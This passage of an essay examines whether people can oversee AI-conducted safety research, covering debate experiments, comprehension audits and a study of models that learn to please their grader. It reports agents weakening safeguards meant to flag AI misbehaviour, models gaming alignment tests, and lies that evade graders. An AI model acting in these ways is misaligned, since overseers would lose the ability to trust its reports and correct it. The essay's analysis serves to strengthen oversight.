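5. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence level, and points to the step where the losing argument fails. The judge then applies the concept to new examples written by physicists who took no part in the debate.

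The researchers would assign judges at random to different conditions:

| Condition | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, with its reasons | How well judges do by consulting one model |
| Debate without lessons | How much debate helps when the concept gap remains |
| Debate with lessons from the debaters | Whether interested parties can close the gap |
| Debate after a lesson from an independent physicist | Whether the concept is teachable in the time available |
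| Debate judged by physicists | How well the debates work when there is no gap |

If the independent lesson helped and the debaters' lessons didn't, the problem would be who does the teaching. If neither helped, the concept might take longer to learn. The most worrying result would be judges who became more confident after the debaters' lessons but no better at finding the faulty step or sorting the new examples. Their verdicts might even improve if they had learned to recognise how a dishonest debater tends to write.

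The experiment would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, researchers need about 350 judgments in each condition, or 1,750 in all. If each judge ruled on ten claims, that would take 175 judges, and somewhat more in practice because one person's verdicts aren't independent. At an hour per claim, the judging would take at least 1,750 hours of specialists' time.

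Physicists already have the concepts in this version, so it can't show what happens when nobody has them. Machine-checked proofs now make that testable too. An AI could define a new mathematical concept and use it to prove a result that people can state in familiar terms. Lean could confirm which of two opposing statements is true before any mathematician had learned the concept. Mathematicians could then judge a debate about which statement is true, without seeing the proof.

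## Can people oversee AI safety research they cannot follow?

Lean can settle which side was right in a debate about a theorem, but nothing comparable can settle whether an AI system is safe, because people have no agreed formal statement of safety. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, whereas a definition of safety has to cover which harms count, in which situations, and how often they can be tolerated. A definition precise enough to check may miss the danger people had in mind. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes a researcher who made this point about limits on automated AI research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

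The most important test of an AI system is how it behaves once it could do serious damage and get away with it. Developers can simulate that situation, but a capable model may recognise the simulation. If the system behaves badly in the real situation, people may not get a second chance to test it.

An AI doing safety research may also have a stake in the verdict. Lean's kernel gives the same answer whatever a proof's author wants, but an AI that helps to design monitoring for AI systems is working on its own supervision. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape supervision, since they may only have been removing something that blocked another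 task, but their motive makes little difference to anyone relying on the safeguards.

### How much of the research AI already does

In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes gives the figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
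| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that the rise isn't purely a rise in ability, because researchers may have changed what they hand over. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that humans are "still central to AI development".

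OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. The company attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The tally doesn't show how much of the safety work agents did.

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. A person can do all of that without understanding the result. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

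### Research that experiments can check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, divides safety research by how people can evaluate it. Much of it is empirical, such as measuring how often a model lies. He expects people to evaluate this about as well as they evaluate biology or physics, where their record is decent. He calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal methods help much to evaluate it. An argument that some plan would keep a superhuman system under control could be conceptual. Relativity required difficult conceptual thinking, but it doesn't meet this definition because people could test its predictions. People have a worse record in fields similar to conceptual safety research, such as philosophy and futurism.

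Carlsmith's main reason for optimism about the empirical part of safety research is that companies will want AI systems that do good biology and computer science, so they will pay to find ways to evaluate that work. Empirical safety research can then use the same methods, unless AI systems deliberately do worse work on safety than on other subjects.

One reader replied that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. For example, in some sources nerve cells take about 1 millisecond to reabsorb the chemicals they signal with, and in others about 10. Repeating the experiments behind these numbers would only confirm both. The reader thinks the shorter time is how long the chemicals take to drift out of the gap between cells, and that somebody wrongly assumed they were being reabsorbed.

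Carlsmith answered that experiments could test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. That seems right, but somebody has to propose it first. Suppose a lab asks an AI reviewer whether a safety paper overlooks anything important. People can usually check any omission the AI names, but if it finds nothing, they can't tell whether the paper is complete.

Carlsmith doubts that this is much worse for safety than for other research. The incentives for safety work look weaker than he allows, though.

 

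A developer loses money if its AI overlooks a cheaper way to train models, and a rival may find that method, but if the AI overlooks a flaw in a test of honesty, nobody loses anything until the flaw has consequences.

### Judges who share a mistake

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks people can't reliably recognise a good plan for aligning a superhuman AI, whether they read the plan alone or hear two AIs argue about it. Debate can break the plan into small questions, but people may share a misconception about some of them, and then adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, that figure falls to about 2%.

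Judges who toss coins have no systematic bias, but they are useless. In a public discussion in 2026, Yudkowsky asked Irving, one of the researchers who proposed debate, what other property judges need. Irving called it a good question and said he might have to get back to him. The guarantees for debate don't settle the question, because they mostly assume that the human answers are correct.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to a 1990s inventor's design for a spacecraft drive that was supposed to work without pushing anything backwards. Every part of the drive obeyed the conservation of momentum, so no arrangement of the parts could violate it. The comparison is too strong, because combining people's answers in the right way can sometimes reveal the truth even when the majority is wrong. For example, researchers can ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and how many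 others will say yes. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, so "no" gets more votes than people predicted, which is a sign that it is correct. But this method needs a minority who know the answer, and there may be no such minority when the judges have a concept gap.

Another reply is that the problem isn't specific to debate. If human researchers wrote the plans, they would disagree too, and somebody would still have to choose. This is a good defence of debate against other ways of choosing a plan, but it gives no reason to think any method, including debate, is good enough. Yudkowsky says an AI able to solve alignment could fool even him about whether it had.

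Yudkowsky also offers a historical example. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, used a forecast with a median date of 2050 for transformative AI, and he published a critique of it. He says that when the funder later offered prizes for essays that challenged its views, all of them went to essays that argued for later dates or lower risk. His critics point out that a median of 2050 already meant even odds of an earlier date, and that in his own critique he expected models like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond that level. After years of further evidence, people still disagree about who argued better, which supports his general point more than his reading of the case.

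Yudkowsky's argument shows that debate isn't guaranteed to protect against mistakes that judges share, but not how often judges would share mistakes on the questions that decide debates about safety. Researchers could measure how often this happens on questions with known answers.

### Buying work you could not do yourself

People often pay for work they couldn't do themselves. John F. Kennedy couldn't have designed a Moon rocket, but anyone could see whether the astronauts had landed and come back. A reader of an essay by John Wentworth concluded from such cases that a non-expert can outsource any achievable task by splitting it into parts, provided they can verify each part and offer a reward that competent people find credible. If so, the managers of an AI company could use safety research they don't follow, as long as they could recognise success.

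Wentworth thinks that buyers who lack expertise usually get poor work. His uncle, who is in the septic business, paid for a simple app to keep track of customers and got a slow, buggy one. The uncle noticed the problems, but he couldn't have picked a competent programmer in advance, and he couldn't afford to keep buying apps until one was good. Louis XV, who died of smallpox in 1774, had plenty of money and status to offer for a vaccine, but there was then no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

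Dividing up the work can take as much expertise as doing it. A manager might verify that a lie detector scores 95% on a test, that a new model passes the detector, and that the code has no known bugs. The manager would still need to know whether those results together show that the model is safe to release. If the detector misses kinds of lies the test didn't include, the manager could verify all three results correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

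Both sides accept that people can't safely outsource what they can't verify. Wentworth proposes that people study alignment themselves, because each thing they learn lets them verify more of what an AI produces. In the meantime, AI systems can do useful work on parts of the research that have clear checks, such as looking for cases where a proposed safety method fails. People can often confirm a case that they couldn't have found themselves.

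### Auditing the people who approve the work

If overseers need to understand the research, a lab has to find out whether they do. In October 2026 Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield proposed comprehension audits for this purpose. Auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the way a model learns, much as examiners question a doctoral student:

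1. The auditors choose a piece of work, sometimes at random, and study its code, results and history.
2. They give the team short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
3. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

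A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything, and the lab would have to withdraw affected releases. At least one person on the team must thoroughly understand each important part of the design, the code and the process. Good familiarity with the findings is enough. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because experts in the field mostly can't.

That exemption is reasonable, but it limits what passing the audit shows. Bodkin and colleagues also don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. A team could therefore explain its experiment perfectly, pass, and still be wrong about whether its model is safe.

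Some evidence suggests that human review is becoming less thorough. Bodkin and colleagues studied code from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, and work inside the leading labs may look different.

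A trial with 22 audits would take two auditors about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly 1,000 hours for the auditors and 150 for the lab's staff, not counting the time to give the auditors access. That is cheap for a company of this kind. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the amount of AI-written work, either. If nobody properly understands a fraction f of the work, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

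1 − (1 − f)^n.

If f is 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. If f is 5%, it takes 90 audits, which would take 45 weeks at the trial's rate of two a week.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Random audits are much better at detecting widespread ignorance than a single dangerous mistake. If a lab produces 1,000 pieces of work and one is dangerous, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. Auditors can improve those odds by choosing work that looks risky.

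Both the staff and the auditors have to keep pace with the AI's research. If AI produced research faster than people could learn it, more teams would fail the audits and the lab would have to slow down. Bodkin and colleagues intend the slowdown, but they acknowledge that competition could push labs to weaken the audits. No lab has tried the audits yet. If a trial found no gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

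### When the check becomes the reward

Even a good reviewer is likely to approve a bad plan if an AI gets enough attempts. Suppose a reviewer rejects 95% of bad safety plans, and a lab keeps asking for new plans until one passes. If the first 100 plans are all bad and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. Training makes this worse because the model also learns which kinds of plans pass.

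Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what models learn from this. They use "grader" for whatever scores a model's output, which could be a program used in training, a test or a monitor after release. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards will behave identically whenever the two coincide. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed:

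1. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles. In these, the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They made a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each set.
4. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish.

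The more the two copies differ, the more the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the grader. The researchers tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at ability and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
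| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A developer who saw only the 9% would have thought the later version was more honest.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. In o3, the trend towards pleasing the grader appeared only on some coding and alignment tasks, and its strength varied. Models that have had safety training may behave differently.

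The most important consequence for safety research is that a high score on an alignment test may be weak evidence of why a model behaves well. Suppose 30% of the models a lab might produce are grader-pleasers, and that both they and the well-intentioned models always pass the test. Then 30% of the models that pass are still grader-pleasers. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may not help either, if it only changes a model's beliefs about what gets rewarded in those situations. The same could happen if developers reward a model for winning debates in front of a human judge.

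### Does a training change reduce deception?

Suppose a lab claims that a change to its training reduces deception. It gave the old and new versions of a model 1,000 tasks each in which lying would help, and an AI grader read the results. The grader found lies in 12% of the old version's answers and 4% of the new version's. People could check different parts of the claim in different ways:

| Part of the claim | What it takes to check |
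|---|---|
| The drop wasn't luck | Experiment: repeat the training several times with and without the change, and report every run |
| The change caused the drop | Experiment: compare it with the same amount of unrelated training |
| The drop carries over to new tasks | Experiment: have another team write tasks after the training ends |
| The model isn't just pleasing the grader | Experiment: change its beliefs about what the grader rewards |
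| No test task appears word for word in the training data | Proof: search all the data by computer |
| The program that calculates the percentages matches its specification | Proof: check it with a proof assistant |
| The grader notices the lies that matter | Understanding, with some help from experiments |
| The tasks cover what people mean by deception | Understanding |

The experiments would take some care but no unusual insight. With 1,000 tasks for each version, a drop of eight points is very unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. A second training run might still give a different result, so the lab should repeat the training.

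The grader is a bigger problem, because the measured rate is the product of two others:

share of answers with a detected lie = share with a lie × share of lies the grader detects.

If the old version lied in 15% of its answers and the grader caught 80% of the lies, the measured rate of lying would be 12%. If the new version also lied in 15% of its answers but the grader caught only 27% of the lies, the measured rate would be 4%. The lab would still report that lying fell from 12% to 4%, although the model lied as often as before and its lies had only become harder to catch.

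Researchers can test the grader on lies they know how to write by planting them in transcripts and counting how many it finds. But they couldn't plant a lie that depends on a concept they don't understand, such as a false step in an argument about theta lifts, and a grader trained on their examples might miss such a lie.

A proof can't fill this gap, because nobody has a formal statement of "the model doesn't deceive people". Programmers could prove that a filter blocks every answer that contradicts a certain database, but a model can deceive someone without contradicting any database, by choosing which true facts to mention. More generally, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, a correct verdict doesn't limit what else a judge comes to believe.

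Somebody therefore has to understand deception well enough to notice what the tasks leave out. For example, every task might end within an hour, though the lab wants to use the model on projects that last for weeks, or the tasks might test for false statements but not for misleading omissions. Once a person or an AI points out such a gap, the lab can usually design an experiment to test it. Until then, the lab can say that the grader found fewer lies on these tasks, but not that the model has become less deceptive.
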